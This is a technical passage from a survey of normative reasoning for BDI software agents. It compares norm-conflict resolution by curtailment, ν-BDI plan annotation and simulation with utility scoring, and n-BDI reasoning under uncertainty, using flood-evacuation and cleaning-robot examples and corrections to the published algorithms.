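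Both the norm-aware and the obedient agent took about 13 seconds to select an action on a 2.4 GHz computer. A modern machine would be faster, but the number of combinations would still grow exponentially. The plan was also small, with fifty combinations of five possible moves and ten possible final steps.

Oren and colleagues suggest two ways to speed up the search. The agent could estimate how much utility the rest of a plan will bring, for example by assuming it will commit no more violations or by sampling some possible continuations. It could also abandon partial plans that look much worse than the best one so far, at the risk of discarding one that would have improved later. The search can also stop early and return the best complete plan it has found.

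Even a faster version of the method could not represent a norm that comes into force because of the weather or a rising river, since only actions and existing norms can trigger a normative rule. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, point out that an agent using this approach has to start again when a step fails and invalidates the rest of the plan. They also group the approach with methods that customise plans to ensure compliance, though that description fits the obedient version better, since the norm-aware agent can choose to break a norm.

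### Resolving conflicts by narrowing norms

The agent in the bomb-clearing test resolves a conflict between norms by breaking the one whose violation harms it less. Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, change the norms instead. They keep one of the conflicting norms intact and narrow the other until the two no longer overlap, which they call curtailment.

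Their example concerns where to place a sensor, s1, on a map:

- O deploy(s1, X, Y) ∘ {10 ≤ X ≤ 50, 5 ≤ Y ≤ 45}
- F deploy(s1, X, Y) ∘ {5 ≤ X ≤ 60, 15 ≤ Y ≤ 40}

The norms overlap where 10 ≤ X ≤ 50 and 15 ≤ Y ≤ 40. (The article prints the upper limit for X as 60, but the obligation stops at 50.) To narrow the prohibition, the method takes each of the obligation's four constraints in turn, negates it and adds it to a copy of the prohibition. This gives four prohibitions, with the added conditions X < 10, X > 50, Y < 5 and Y > 45. The last two cannot apply, because the original prohibition covers only Y from 15 to 40, so the method discards them. Two remain:

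- F deploy(s1, X, Y) ∘ {5 ≤ X < 10, 15 ≤ Y ≤ 40}
- F deploy(s1, X, Y) ∘ {50 < X ≤ 60, 15 ≤ Y ≤ 40}

If the coordinates are whole numbers, the original prohibition covered 1,456 positions. The two narrowed prohibitions still cover 390 of these, whereas dropping the original would have permitted all 1,456.

The method can still change more than it needs to. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat any overlap between a prohibition and an obligation as a conflict if both apply to the same agent at the same time. But an agent that only has to place the sensor once could put it at any of 615 positions, such as (10, 5), that satisfy the obligation and lie outside the prohibited area. By the 2011 formula these norms do not conflict, so nobody would need to narrow either of them. Oren and colleagues, who include Vasconcelos and Meneguzzi, call the earlier approach overcautious because it detects conflicts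 that may never arise when the agents act.

Narrowing also works better for prohibitions than for obligations. If the method narrowed the obligation in this example, it would produce one obligation to place the sensor where Y is between 5 and 14 and another to place it where Y is between 41 and 45. Under the article's test, an agent complies with an obligation by performing a matching action before the obligation expires, so the agent would have to place the sensor twice. The result would be worse on the conditional reading, because no single position satisfies both obligations. Keeping only one of them would avoid the problem.

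### Which norm should give way

The system needs a policy for choosing which norm to narrow. Vasconcelos and colleagues formalise two traditional legal principles: the more recent norm prevails (*lex posterior*), and the norm from the higher authority does (*lex superior*). If no policy covers a conflict, their algorithm narrows the new norm.

*Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) illustrates how much the choice of which norm to narrow matters. In its example, an agent should work from 09:00 to 17:00 and take a lunch break from 12:00 to 13:00. Narrowing the work norm leaves two periods of work with lunch between them, but narrowing the lunch norm removes the break entirely, because all of it falls within working hours.

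A third principle, *lex specialis*, would favour the lunch norm because it is more specific. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, argue that this principle is misleading. Someone who must cook on Monday but must not cook vegetables can obey both norms by cooking something else, so the specific prohibition only seems to override the obligation. In the conflicts they count as real, the later norm takes precedence. A later obligation to help cook vegetables creates an exception to an earlier ban on cooking them, whereas a later ban overrides the obligation entirely.

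Santos and colleagues distinguish a conflict, in which one norm requires what another forbids, from an inconsistency, in which one norm permits what another forbids. In an inconsistency, the agent can always avoid a violation by not using the permission. Vasconcelos and colleagues narrow norms in both cases, while the 2011 system treats the permission as an exception to the prohibition, so it has no inconsistency to resolve.

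Two norms can also conflict when they name different actions, if one action involves the other. In the rescue scenario of Vasconcelos and colleagues, a commander must evacuate stranded aid workers, but bad weather has led to a ban on flying helicopters. The system records that evacuating people involves gathering intelligence, flying a helicopter to them and lifting them out, so it applies the obligation to each of these actions and finds the conflict over flying. Narrowing the ban would allow the commander to fly to the workers' position, but the weather would be just as dangerous. The commander could instead ask for help from a partner team with helicopters outside the storm, which would require an exception to a ban on sharing intelligence. The method presents both options, and the team decides between them.

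### The cost of keeping narrowed norms

Narrowing can produce many norms. If a new norm clashes with n existing ones, each with c constraints, it may split into c copies at the first clash, and each copy may split again at the next, producing up to cⁿ copies. Ten existing norms with four constraints each could produce more than a million. Vasconcelos and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice and suggest dividing the norms among separate activities to keep each set small.

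Joyce avoids this growth by treating narrowing as a single abstract step, in which an agent follows the preferred norm whenever it applies and can be obeyed, and otherwise follows the other one. The method sorts norms into groups without internal conflicts, ranks the groups and narrows each norm against those already accepted. Its running time grows at most with the cube of the number of norms. It keeps every norm in some form, although some may end up with no effect. It is faster partly because it leaves out the detailed work on constraints that slows the earlier method.

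The system must also be able to undo a change. If the commander cancels the order to place the sensor, the prohibition should again cover all 1,456 positions. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore keep a history of the norms added. To remove one, the system goes back to the point before that norm was added and adds the later norms again, which can also take exponential time.

Olson and colleagues object that long chains of edits to norms are hard to maintain. Their calculus works from the full record of dated statements, as does the assistant that handles Karli's medical records, so nobody has to rewrite an old norm when a new one overrides it. But they prove their results only for the norms of a single person or institution, and they leave merging norms from different sources to future work.

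## Attaching norm constraints to the steps of a plan

The agent in the bomb-clearing test was slow because it evaluated every possible way of carrying out its plan. A year later, in 2012, Meneguzzi and the same three colleagues published ν-BDI (the ν stands for norms), a method that needs less computation. The agent keeps all its plans and attaches each active norm's constraints to the steps that the norm governs. When an event calls for a plan, the agent compares the plan's values with these constraints before it takes the first step.

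For example, the cleaning robot would keep its general plan clean(R) and attach the constraint R ≠ classifRoom to the step where it enters the room. It could then still use the plan for the other nineteen rooms.

### Updating the active norms

The agent stores its norms among its beliefs. In every reasoning cycle, after taking in new information, it updates the norms in two passes:

1. For each norm, it finds every substitution that makes the activation condition true, and it adds an active norm for each one.
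2. It goes through the active norms and removes those whose expiration condition now holds.

Suppose a norm requires agents to fly a helicopter over any high-risk area until the weather there turns poor. An agent that believes area 10 is high-risk gains an active norm for that area. If it also believes the weather there is poor, the first pass adds the active norm and the second removes it.

The agent keeps the original norm among its beliefs, so the norm can come into force again for each new confidential meeting, which was not possible in the 2009 design.

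The paper's definition of when a norm is in effect differs slightly from this procedure. The definition requires the activation condition to stay true the whole time, whereas the procedure removes a norm only when its expiration condition holds. If area 10 stops being high-risk while the weather is good, the helicopter obligation ends under the definition but continues under the procedure. In the 2015 version, Meneguzzi and colleagues adopt the procedure's rule.

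### Testing whether a norm governs a step

A norm governs a step if the norm applies to the agent, the step matches the action or state that the norm names, and some values satisfy the norm's constraints. When all three conditions hold, the test returns a substitution that pairs the norm's variables with the plan's.

Norms can apply to states, but most plan steps are actions, so each action has a list of its effects. If the robot's step enter(R) has the effect in(R), a ban on being in the classified room also applies to that step.

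The printed pseudocode fails when a norm names an action, because it compares norms directly only with steps that are not actions. For an action, it checks only the effects. Both norms in the paper's scenario name actions, evacuate(X, Y) and reroute(X, Z). Evacuating an area changes where its residents are, but that effect does not match the formula evacuate(X, Y). Taken literally, the code would treat no step of the flood plan as governed by either norm.

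The example needs a direct comparison between the action and the norm, which the accompanying text describes. But in that text, the check on effects makes sure that they do not match the norm, while in the code one of them must match. A working version should accept a match with either the action or one of its effects. The test that Vasconcelos and colleagues published earlier compares the action itself with the norm.

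The returned substitution should only pair up variables, although the paper describes it as satisfying the norm's constraints. If it also picked a solution, such as Z = 4 for the constraint 3 ≤ Z ≤ 5, the agent would attach 3 ≤ 4 ≤ 5 to the step, which is always true and so wouldn't restrict anything.

### Annotating the flood plan

The agent next applies the test to every step of every plan in its library, once for each active norm. If an obligation governs the step, the agent attaches the obligation's constraints unchanged. If a prohibition governs it, the agent attaches the negated constraints. It then gathers the constraints from all of a plan's steps into one annotation for that plan.

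In the 2012 scenario, the flood plan's steps are isolate(X), evacuate(X, Y) and reroute(X, Z), and there are two norms:

- **A prohibition,** F evacuate(X, Y) ∘ {Y = W}, which lasts while area W is unsafe.
- **An obligation,** O reroute(X, Z) ∘ {X + 1 ≤ Z ≤ X + 3}, which lasts while area X is unsafe and keeps diverted traffic in nearby areas.

The paper assumes these produce three active norms: the prohibition with W = 3, the prohibition with W = 6 and the obligation with X = 2.

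| Step | Active norms that govern it | Constraints the agent attaches |
|---|---|---|
| isolate(X) | None | None |
| evacuate(X, Y) | No evacuation into area 3 or area 6 | Y ≠ 3 and Y ≠ 6 |
| reroute(X, Z) | Traffic around area 2 must use areas 3 to 5 | 3 ≤ Z ≤ 5 |

Suppose area 2 floods. Moving its residents to area 4 and sending traffic through area 5 satisfies the annotation. Moving the residents to area 3 or sending traffic through area 6 violates it. If the region has seven areas, and Y and Z can each be any area except 2, the plan has 36 instances, of which 12 satisfy the annotation.

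Meneguzzi and colleagues point out that if an agent instead checked each step just before carrying it out, it might get partway through a plan before discovering that the plan was undesirable. With the collected annotation, the agent can reject an evacuation to area 3 before it has closed area 2 to newcomers.

Collecting the constraints also exposes conflicts that comparing them in pairs would miss. If three more prohibitions ruled out areas 3, 4 and 5 for diverted traffic, the constraints in the annotation would have no solution. The agent could then tell that it couldn't use the plan without violating a norm, but not which norms were responsible. The paper's flow chart includes a step for resolving conflicts, but in the text resolving them is left to future work.

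### The cost of annotation

Meneguzzi and colleagues calculate the computation required by multiplying the number of plans, the number of steps in the longest plan, and the number of active norms. A library of 50 plans with up to 6 steps each, under 20 active norms, would need at most 6,000 tests. One more norm would add at most 300 tests, whereas one more normative rule in the 2011 system could double the number of combinations.

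The text also lists the number of roles as a factor, although the formula omits it. More importantly, the formula counts how many times the agent applies the scope test but leaves out the work of solving the constraints within each test, which depends on how complicated they are.

The agent can rebuild the annotations from the current norms at any time, so it doesn't have to track which norm blocked which plan. When the ban on the classified room ends before the ban on the laboratory, only the constraint that the classified-room ban placed on clean(R) disappears.

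### How the published rule negates a range

The evacuation prohibition has only one constraint, Y = W, so its negation is Y ≠ W. For a prohibition with several constraints, the paper's rule is to negate each constraint separately and require all the negations to hold.

This rule fails for any range. Suppose a norm forbids moving an object to a position where 100 ≤ X ≤ 500. The rule turns the two constraints, X ≥ 100 and X ≤ 500, into X < 100 and X > 500, and no number satisfies both. The annotation then has no solution, so the agent loses the entire plan while the norm is in force, just as under plan suppression.

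The correct negation uses "or". To avoid the range, the agent needs X < 100 or X > 500:

¬(γ₁ ∧ γ₂) = ¬γ₁ ∨ ¬γ₂

When the constraints concern different variables, the published rule leaves the agent some choices but still removes lawful ones. For example, the robot has twenty rooms, five cleaning products and a ban on using bleach in the classified room. The ban covers one of the hundred combinations of room and product. The correct annotation requires a room other than the classified one or a product other than bleach, which leaves 99 combinations. The published rule requires both, so the robot can use only four products in nineteen rooms. That leaves 76 combinations and excludes 23 lawful ones.

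If a prohibition has at least one constraint, this error never allows a violation, because values that fail every constraint also fail at least one. It only restricts the agent more than the norm does, which is the fault the paper was meant to correct in earlier designs.

"And" is correct between separate prohibitions. The constraints Y ≠ 3 and Y ≠ 6 come from two active norms, and the agent has to comply with both.

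The mistake is odd because these researchers had handled negation correctly before. The algorithm that Oren and colleagues published in 2011 negates a prohibition's constraints as a whole. Vasconcelos and colleagues turn the "and" into "or" when they negate constraints, which is why their narrowed sensor prohibition splits into two. Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues negate constraints the same way in *Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments via Unification and Constraints*, and explain that a norm with an "or" in its constraints must become a separate norm for each alternative.

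When a prohibition is split in two, the agent must comply with both, but when a plan's annotation says X < 100 or X > 500, the agent needs to satisfy only one side. The 2012 notation joins constraints only with "and", so the designer would need a separate copy of the plan for each side. A ban on the region where 100 ≤ X ≤ 500 and 5 ≤ Y ≤ 45 would need four copies, and three such bans on different steps could need 4³ = 64. It would be simpler to attach the original constraints and check that they do not all hold, which the agent can do by substitution once every variable has a value.

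### Prohibitions with nothing to negate

A prohibition without constraints produces the opposite error. Suppose a norm forbids vacuuming any room, F vacuum(R). Under the scope test, the norm governs the robot's vacuuming step, but it has no constraints to negate, so the robot attaches nothing to the step. The robot then treats the step as unrestricted and breaks the norm. A prohibition without constraints should make the step unavailable for every value of R.

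A norm can also specify a particular value without using a constraint. F evacuate(X, 3) forbids evacuation into area 3, but the agent would again attach nothing. The 2012 norm avoids this with an extra variable W and the constraint Y = W. The 2015 version omits that constraint, which is harmless because the later agent simulates its plans and doesn't rely on annotations.

Vasconcelos and colleagues had a general solution. They replace everything in the norm's formula with new variables and add equations to the constraints, so the evacuation ban becomes:

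F evacuate(X′, Y′) ∘ {X′ = X, Y′ = 3}

Here X stands for any area, so X′ can never differ from it. The correct negation is X′ ≠ X or Y′ ≠ 3. The first part is impossible, so the constraint rightly reduces to Y′ ≠ 3. The vacuuming ban becomes F vacuum(R′) ∘ {R′ = R}. Its negation, R′ ≠ R, is impossible for every room, so the agent is rightly barred from vacuuming at all.

This solution works only with the correct negation. Under the 2012 rule, the agent would have to satisfy both X′ ≠ X and Y′ ≠ 3, so it could not evacuate anyone anywhere.

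### Obligations that reach too far

The obligation in the flood scenario concerns traffic around area 2, but the constraint attached to the plan, 3 ≤ Z ≤ 5, isn't limited to that area. The agent annotates the plan as a template, before X has a value. The scope test matches reroute(X, Z) with reroute(2, Z) by setting X to 2, and the agent attaches the limits on Z without recording that they depend on X being 2. If area 7 floods next, the agent will have to divert that area's traffic through areas 3 to 5, although no active norm requires it.

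The paper's example hides how serious this is. Both norms come into force when an area becomes unsafe, so if areas 2, 3 and 6 are unsafe, the update procedure produces six active norms, not the three listed. One of the missing norms sensibly forbids evacuating people into area 2. The other two are obligations to divert traffic around area 3 through areas 4 to 6, and around area 6 through areas 7 to 9. The agent would attach all three ranges to the same step:

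3 ≤ Z ≤ 5 and 4 ≤ Z ≤ 6 and 7 ≤ Z ≤ 9

No area satisfies all of them, so the agent could not use the flood plan anywhere. Each range should apply only to its own area. For example, if X = 2, then 3 ≤ Z ≤ 5. The agent could also annotate the plan only after the event had given X a value. With X = 2, only the obligation for area 2 would match, and the 12 lawful instances would be available again.

It is also unclear what the obligation requires. The paper assumes for simplicity that a norm's variables range over all values, which would oblige the agent to divert traffic through each of areas 3, 4 and 5. Meneguzzi and colleagues (2015) require only one suitable action. The annotation fits neither interpretation, because it restricts every rerouting step in a plan but does not require the plan to contain one. This matches the conditional reading of obligations from 2011.

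Suppose a plan diverts lorries through area 4 and cars through area 7. On the 2015 reading, diverting the lorries would fulfil the obligation, so the cars could take that route. The annotation would rule out this plan because it limits both steps to areas 3 to 5. But a plan that only closed area 2 to newcomers would receive no constraints and pass as compliant, although it diverted no traffic.

Meneguzzi and colleagues state that an agent can carry out a plan without violating any active norm if the plan's annotation has a solution. For obligations, this is true only on the conditional reading.

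### Violations the early check can miss

The check at instantiation relies on all of a plan's variables having values by then. In the 2012 flood plan, only X has one, because the event specifies the flooded area and the context condition requires only that this area be high-risk. The agent can establish that lawful choices exist for Y and Z, but it must check the constraints again when it picks those areas. The 2015 plan includes Y and Z in its context condition, so both have values from the start.

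The annotation also covers only a plan's own steps. If a step is a subgoal, the agent selects another plan for it later and checks that plan then. A robot whose evening round included the classified room could clean the lobby before finding that it could not continue without violating a norm.

A norm that comes into force after the check raises a similar problem. The agent may choose to evacuate people to area 4 and then learn that area 4 is unsafe. The main loop of the printed interpreter updates the norms, selects a plan and then calls a procedure to carry out a step, but it doesn't pass the updated norms to that procedure.

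### Why the agent ranks plans as well as filtering them

Meneguzzi and colleagues first used the annotations as a filter. When an event arrived, the agent filled in the event's values and took the first plan whose annotation had a solution. This kept the agent's choices in line with norms that changed while the agent was running, but they judged the method inadequate.

An agent that takes the first compliant plan never compares it with the others, some of which may also fulfil obligations. If the plan that only closes the flooded area came before the full flood plan in the library, the agent would always choose the shorter one. It would break no prohibition, but it would leave the residents where they were and the traffic unchanged.

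With a filter, the agent also cannot deliberately break a norm. Suppose only areas 3 and 6 have room for the residents of area 2. Every workable evacuation then breaks a prohibition, so the agent rejects them all, even if staying in area 2 is more dangerous than moving to area 3.

They therefore ranked plans by net utility, and the agent chooses the highest-ranked plan. A plan gains utility for succeeding and for complying with norms, and loses utility for violating them. To use invented numbers, if evacuating area 2 added 10 and breaking the prohibition subtracted 4, the agent would move the residents to area 3.

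The paper does not include the ranking procedure, but calls it with an extra input, l, which it does not explain. In 2015, Meneguzzi and colleagues mention limiting how many violations a plan may contain, and l may have been such a limit. They report implementing the 2012 algorithms, but their only support for the algorithms is the evacuation scenario, and they give no measurements of speed or of how many violations the agent avoided.

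The printed annotation also lacks information needed for the ranking. It merges the constraints from different norms without recording which norm each came from. When an instance fails, the agent can tell that the instance would violate at least one norm, but not whether it would violate one minor norm or three serious ones. To judge how serious the violations are, the agent has to compare the instance with each norm separately.

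## Simulating each plan instance before choosing one

To rank plan instances, an agent has to know which norms each one would fulfil or violate, including norms that the plan itself brings into force. The agent could not work this out from the constraints that the 2012 method attached to a plan's steps. In the 2015 version of ν-BDI, by Meneguzzi and colleagues, the agent therefore runs each instance on a copy of its beliefs before committing to one. It counts the norms that each instance fulfils and violates, computes a score from the counts and selects the instance with the highest score.

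### What the agent knows about its actions

Simulating a plan requires a description of each action's effects, which most BDI interpreters lack. In ν-BDI, the designer describes every action by its name, its scope, and the beliefs it adds and removes. The scope determines whom or what the action affects.

| Action | Scope | Beliefs added | Beliefs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| isolate(X) | No condition | X is blocked, and area X + 1 is unsafe | None |
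| evacuate(X, Y) | Every person in X | These people are in Y, and X is clear | These people are in X |
| deploy(Z, X) | Every emergency worker in Z | These workers are in X, X is secured, and area X + 1 is safe | These workers are in Z, and area X + 1 is unsafe |

The scope differs from the action's preconditions, which determine whether the agent can take the action. For example, evacuate(X, Y) requires X to be a high-risk area and Y not to be. The designer puts these requirements in the plan's context condition, where the agent finds one value for each variable. The agent works out the scope only when it carries out the action, and it includes every match. In the flood example, John and Mary are in area 1, so evacuate(1, 2) moves both. If the person to move were an ordinary plan variable, the agent would pick John or Mary and leave the other behind.

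The agent checks a plan's context condition before the first step, so the condition can't include a precondition that depends on an earlier step. For example, staff can enter area 1 only after the evacuation has cleared it. The designer can assume that the evacuation will work, as in the flood plan, or make the deployment a subgoal with its own plan, whose context condition the agent checks when it reaches that subgoal.

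### How simulated actions start and end norms

After each simulated action, the agent updates the copied beliefs and then the active norms. A norm does not become active if its expiration condition already holds or an identical norm is already active. Each activation gets its own identifier, so if the cleaning robot breaks Monday's ban on the classified room, the record of that violation stays separate from Tuesday's ban.

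The instance with Y = 2 and Z = 3 runs as follows:

| Simulated action | Main changes in belief | Effect on norms |
|---|---|---|
| isolate(1) | Area 1 is blocked, and area 2 is unsafe | F evacuate(X, 2) comes into force |
| evacuate(1, 2) | John and Mary are in area 2, and area 1 is clear | The instance violates the prohibition, and O deploy(Z, 1) ∘ {2 ≤ Z ≤ 4} comes into force |
| deploy(3, 1) | Area 1 is secured, and area 2 is safe | The instance fulfils the obligation, and both norms end |

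This corrects an error in the paper, which lists the obligation as active immediately after isolate(1). The obligation can activate only when area 1 is clear, and people are still there at that point. The correction changes none of the scores, because the obligation still comes into force before the deployment. Without the correction, an agent whose plan sent staff in before the evacuation would get credit for fulfilling an obligation that was not yet in force.

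The printed simulation procedure also omits a step. It works out which beliefs an action would add and remove, but never makes those changes in the copy. If the procedure were implemented as printed, area 2 would never become unsafe in the simulation, so the prohibition would never come into force and every evacuation would look lawful. The paper's definitions and the agent's main loop both update the beliefs first, so an implementer can fix the procedure by adding one line.

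### When an instance fulfils or violates a norm

A norm applies only to actions that come after the one that activates it. Meneguzzi and colleagues reason that an agent may not control what activates a norm, but is responsible for complying once it knows about the norm. If the norm concerns an action, the agent compares the norm with the name and values of each later action. If the norm concerns a state, the agent checks what it would believe after each later action.

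If the cleaning robot is already in the classified room when the ban begins, the definition gives it one action in which to leave before it violates the ban. The printed algorithm, however, compares a forbidden state only with beliefs that the agent has just added. The robot's belief that it is in the room is not new, so the robot could stay there for the whole meeting without the algorithm recording a violation.

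One suitable action fulfils an obligation and one forbidden action violates a prohibition, so nothing the agent does later can undo either result. Meneguzzi and colleagues state as propositions that if a sequence of belief states fulfils an obligation or violates a prohibition, so does any longer sequence that contains it. The agent can therefore record the result and stop checking that norm. When a norm ends, an unfulfilled obligation counts as violated, and an unviolated prohibition counts as fulfilled.

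The proposition about obligations would fail for an obligation to keep something true, such as keeping a road open all day. One closure would violate the obligation, and the agent could not be sure of fulfilling it until the day ended. Meneguzzi and colleagues leave such obligations to future work.

A norm that is still undecided when the plan finishes doesn't count for or against the plan. If the flood plan stopped after the evacuation, the obligation to deploy staff would remain in force, but it wouldn't count against the plan, because a later plan could still fulfil it.

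The recorded violations are beliefs, so they can also activate other norms. For example, a designer could write an obligation to move people back out of area 2 if the agent has broken the ban on evacuating them there. Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation. The paper mentions the possibility but doesn't develop it.

### Scoring the six flood instances

The agent scores each instance with this formula:

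utility = base utility + (fulfilments × fulfilment weight) − (violations × violation weight)

The base utility is the value of achieving the plan's goal, apart from any norms. In the flood example, it is 0 for every instance and both weights are 1, so the utility is the number of norms fulfilled minus the number violated.

| People go to | Staff come from | Ban on evacuating to area 2 | Duty to deploy from areas 2 to 4 | Utility |
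|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 | Area 3 | Violates | Fulfils | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 4 | Violates | Fulfils | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 5 | Violates | Violates | −2 |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | Fulfils | Fulfils | 2 |
| Area 3 | Area 5 | Fulfils | Violates | 0 |
| Area 4 | Area 5 | Fulfils | Violates | 0 |

All six instances start by isolating area 1, which activates the prohibition. They all end by securing area 1 and making area 2 safe, which ends both norms, so no norm is left undecided. The agent evacuates people to area 3 and brings staff from area 4.

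In discussing these results, the paper mistakenly describes the second instance, instead of the third, as one that deploys staff from area 5. The second instance brings staff from area 4 and fulfils the obligation, as the paper's table shows.

The scores also depend on areas 4 and 5 having emergency workers, but the agent's listed beliefs include only one worker, Lee, who is in area 3. If areas 4 and 5 have none, deploy(4, 1) has nobody in its scope and changes nothing, so the chosen instance would leave area 1 without help. A designer could prevent this by requiring in the context condition that area Z has an emergency worker.

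Only one instance complies fully, partly because the plan's context condition requires Y < Z. This keeps the two areas distinct but also excludes combinations that comply with both norms, such as evacuating people to area 5 and bringing staff from area 3. If the condition were Y ≠ Z, there would be twelve instances, and seven would comply with both norms. Ranking cannot recover the six excluded instances, because the agent only scores instances that satisfy the context condition.

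### Strict compliance and deliberate violation

A designer can make the agent stricter or more willing to break norms by changing the numbers in the formula. The table shows the published scores and two variations. In the first, fulfilling a norm adds nothing to the score. The second is an invented example in which the weights are back at 1, but area 2 has the only shelter with medical equipment, which adds 5 to the base utility of evacuating people there.

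| People go to, staff come from | Published values | Fulfilment weight of 0 | Area 2 worth 5 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 0 | −1 | 5 |
| 2, 4 | 0 | −1 | 5 |
| 2, 5 | −2 | −2 | 3 |
| 3, 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3, 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 4, 5 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

If the base utility and fulfilment weight are both 0, only violations affect the score, so a negative score means that the instance would break a norm. The agent can then comply strictly by discarding every instance with a negative score. It can also stop simulating an instance at its first violation, which lets it reject an evacuation to area 2 without simulating the deployment. The designer has to add this discarding rule, because the published selection procedure picks the highest-scoring instance even when all the scores are negative.

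Strict compliance has the same drawbacks as the 2012 filter. The agent cannot rank fully compliant instances, because they all score 0, and it cannot pursue a goal that requires a violation. Meneguzzi and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent discards an instance only if it has more than a set number of violations. With a limit of one, the agent would keep five of the six flood instances.

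In the shelter example, the agent deliberately breaks the prohibition because evacuating people to area 2, with staff from area 3 or 4, scores 5, while the fully compliant instance scores 2. It does so whenever the advantage of area 2 is greater than the fulfilment weight plus the violation weight, because sending people there loses one reward and incurs one penalty. With both weights at 1, the advantage has to exceed 2. If the violation weight were 10, the advantage would have to exceed 11, and the agent would send people to area 3.

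Meneguzzi and colleagues consider similar cases involving autonomous vehicles at a disaster scene. Norms limit the altitudes at which drones may fly and require boats to turn a certain way to avoid a collision. If the vehicles find a critically ill survivor, the rescue may be worth breaking some of these norms.

### Problems with counting norms

The formula treats all norms as equally important. Sending residents into an unsafe area counts the same as bringing staff from slightly too far away, though the first could kill people. If area 4 becomes unavailable, the winning instance is removed, and two of the three remaining instances score 0: evacuating people to unsafe area 2 with staff from area 3, and evacuating them to area 3 with staff from area 5. Because the two scores are equal, the agent has no reason to prefer the second instance, which is safer.

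Separate weights for each norm would fix this. If violating the prohibition subtracted 5 from the score, the evacuation to area 2 would score −4 and the evacuation to area 3 would still score 0. Meneguzzi and colleagues seem to assume something like this when they suggest that an agent could receive a small reward for partly making up for a violation. But their formula does not allow a smaller reward, because it multiplies all fulfilments by the same weight.

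Rewarding fulfilled prohibitions can also lead an agent to choose a more dangerous plan. Another plan might close area 1 without making area 2 unsafe, then evacuate people to area 3 and bring staff from area 4. It would fulfil the obligation and never activate the prohibition, so it would score 1. The original instance scores 2 because it fulfils the prohibition too, by making area 2 unsafe, sending no one there and then making it safe again. The agent would therefore choose the original instance, earning a point for obeying a prohibition that it had activated itself. A designer could avoid this by rewarding only fulfilled obligations.

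The agent also counts each active norm at most once per instance. A plan that evacuates three groups to area 2 gets the same penalty as a plan that sends one group there. After the first violation, the remaining steps of the plan can break the same norm without increasing the penalty.

### When the forecast is wrong

Meneguzzi and colleagues assume that every action succeeds, because existing BDI architectures did not model how likely an action was to fail or what would happen if it did. The agent therefore gives the winning instance the same score whether the road from area 4 is clear or almost impassable. They propose adding probabilities in future work.

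They also assume that the agent carries out its plans one at a time, with at most one action per reasoning cycle, but many BDI agents alternate between several intentions. Suppose the agent chooses to evacuate people to area 3, but between the first and second steps it isolates area 2 as part of another plan. Under the model's rules, isolating area 2 makes area 3 unsafe, so the evacuation then breaks a prohibition that did not appear in the simulation. The same would happen if another team isolated area 2.

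Subgoals make a plan harder to simulate. In the paper's definition, the simulation follows each subgoal into the plan the agent would select for it, but the printed procedure simulates only the actions in the original plan. A robot using that procedure could give its evening round a perfect score even if one of the subgoals took it into the classified room. Following the definition avoids this error if the robot correctly predicts which plan it will select when it reaches the subgoal.

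In *Anticipatory Thinking in Normative Contexts*, Hübner, Yan and colleagues place ν-BDI among designs that look ahead one plan at a time, so how much warning an agent gets depends on how long its plans are. They also consider it sometimes unrealistic to require a model of every action's effects, since such a model can be hard to define.

Even with a perfect model, the agent can only consider norms whose activation conditions it believes to be true. At the start of the flood example, the agent has no belief about whether areas 3 and 4 are safe. It knows only that they are not high-risk, meaning they contain no buildings such as hospitals and prisons. Because the prohibition activates only for areas the agent believes to be unsafe, the agent treats an area it knows nothing about like a safe one.

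### The cost of simulation

Meneguzzi and colleagues state that handling norms adds very little computational overhead to the agent's reasoning. They also report implementing the algorithms and testing them on the evacuation scenario. However, they give no running times or other measurements, and they leave a detailed complexity analysis to future work.

In the flood example, six instances with three actions each require 18 simulated actions. With n areas that are not high-risk, the condition Y < Z allows n(n − 1)/2 instances, so 20 such areas would give 190 instances and 570 simulated actions, and 100 would give 4,950 instances and 14,850 actions. The agent also has to update its norms after each action.

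The agent can save work by simulating shared steps only once, as the paper suggests. All six flood instances begin with isolate(1), and three of them continue with evacuate(1, 2). Sharing these steps reduces the 18 simulated actions to 10. With 100 areas, it would reduce 14,850 actions to 5,050, although the total would still grow with the square of the number of areas.

Subgoals can increase the amount of computation much faster, because the agent has to score the alternatives for each subgoal to predict its own choice. If an instance has three subgoals with six possible instances each, the agent needs 18 further simulations. If each of those instances also has three subgoals with six possible instances each, it needs another 324. Limiting how far ahead the agent simulates would control the amount of computation, but the agent would then miss violations beyond that limit.

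Adopting the method also takes some engineering. Meneguzzi and colleagues say that, apart from adding norms, they change only how a BDI interpreter ranks and selects plans. But Winikoff and colleagues note that BDI platforms do not provide this kind of look-ahead, and they list ν-BDI among the designs that require a modified platform.

### Deciding with uncertain beliefs

In ν-BDI, the agent either believes something or does not. A separate architecture with a similar name, n-BDI, gives beliefs, desires and intentions degrees between 0 and 1. Criado, Argente and colleagues designed n-BDI for agents that are uncertain about their surroundings and the effects of their actions (*Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*).

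Their example is a firefighter in a burning building, who is obliged to abandon a rescue when it becomes too risky. The firefighter is only half sure that the situation is risky, so it is unclear whether the obligation applies. The agent decides what to do in four steps:

1. **It estimates how important the norm is.** Three experts rate its importance at 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The agent gives less weight to an expert who disagrees with the others, and arrives at 0.64. A simple average would be 0.58.
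2. **It estimates how relevant the norm is now.** It multiplies the norm's importance by its confidence that the situation is risky and its confidence that it is acting as a firefighter: 0.64 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.32.
3. **It compares obeying with disobeying.** For each course, it averages how desirable the consequences are, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Subtracting the result for disobeying from the result for obeying gives its willingness to comply.
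4. **It forms a desire to comply** if its willingness exceeds a threshold. The strength of the desire is the norm's relevance multiplied by the willingness.

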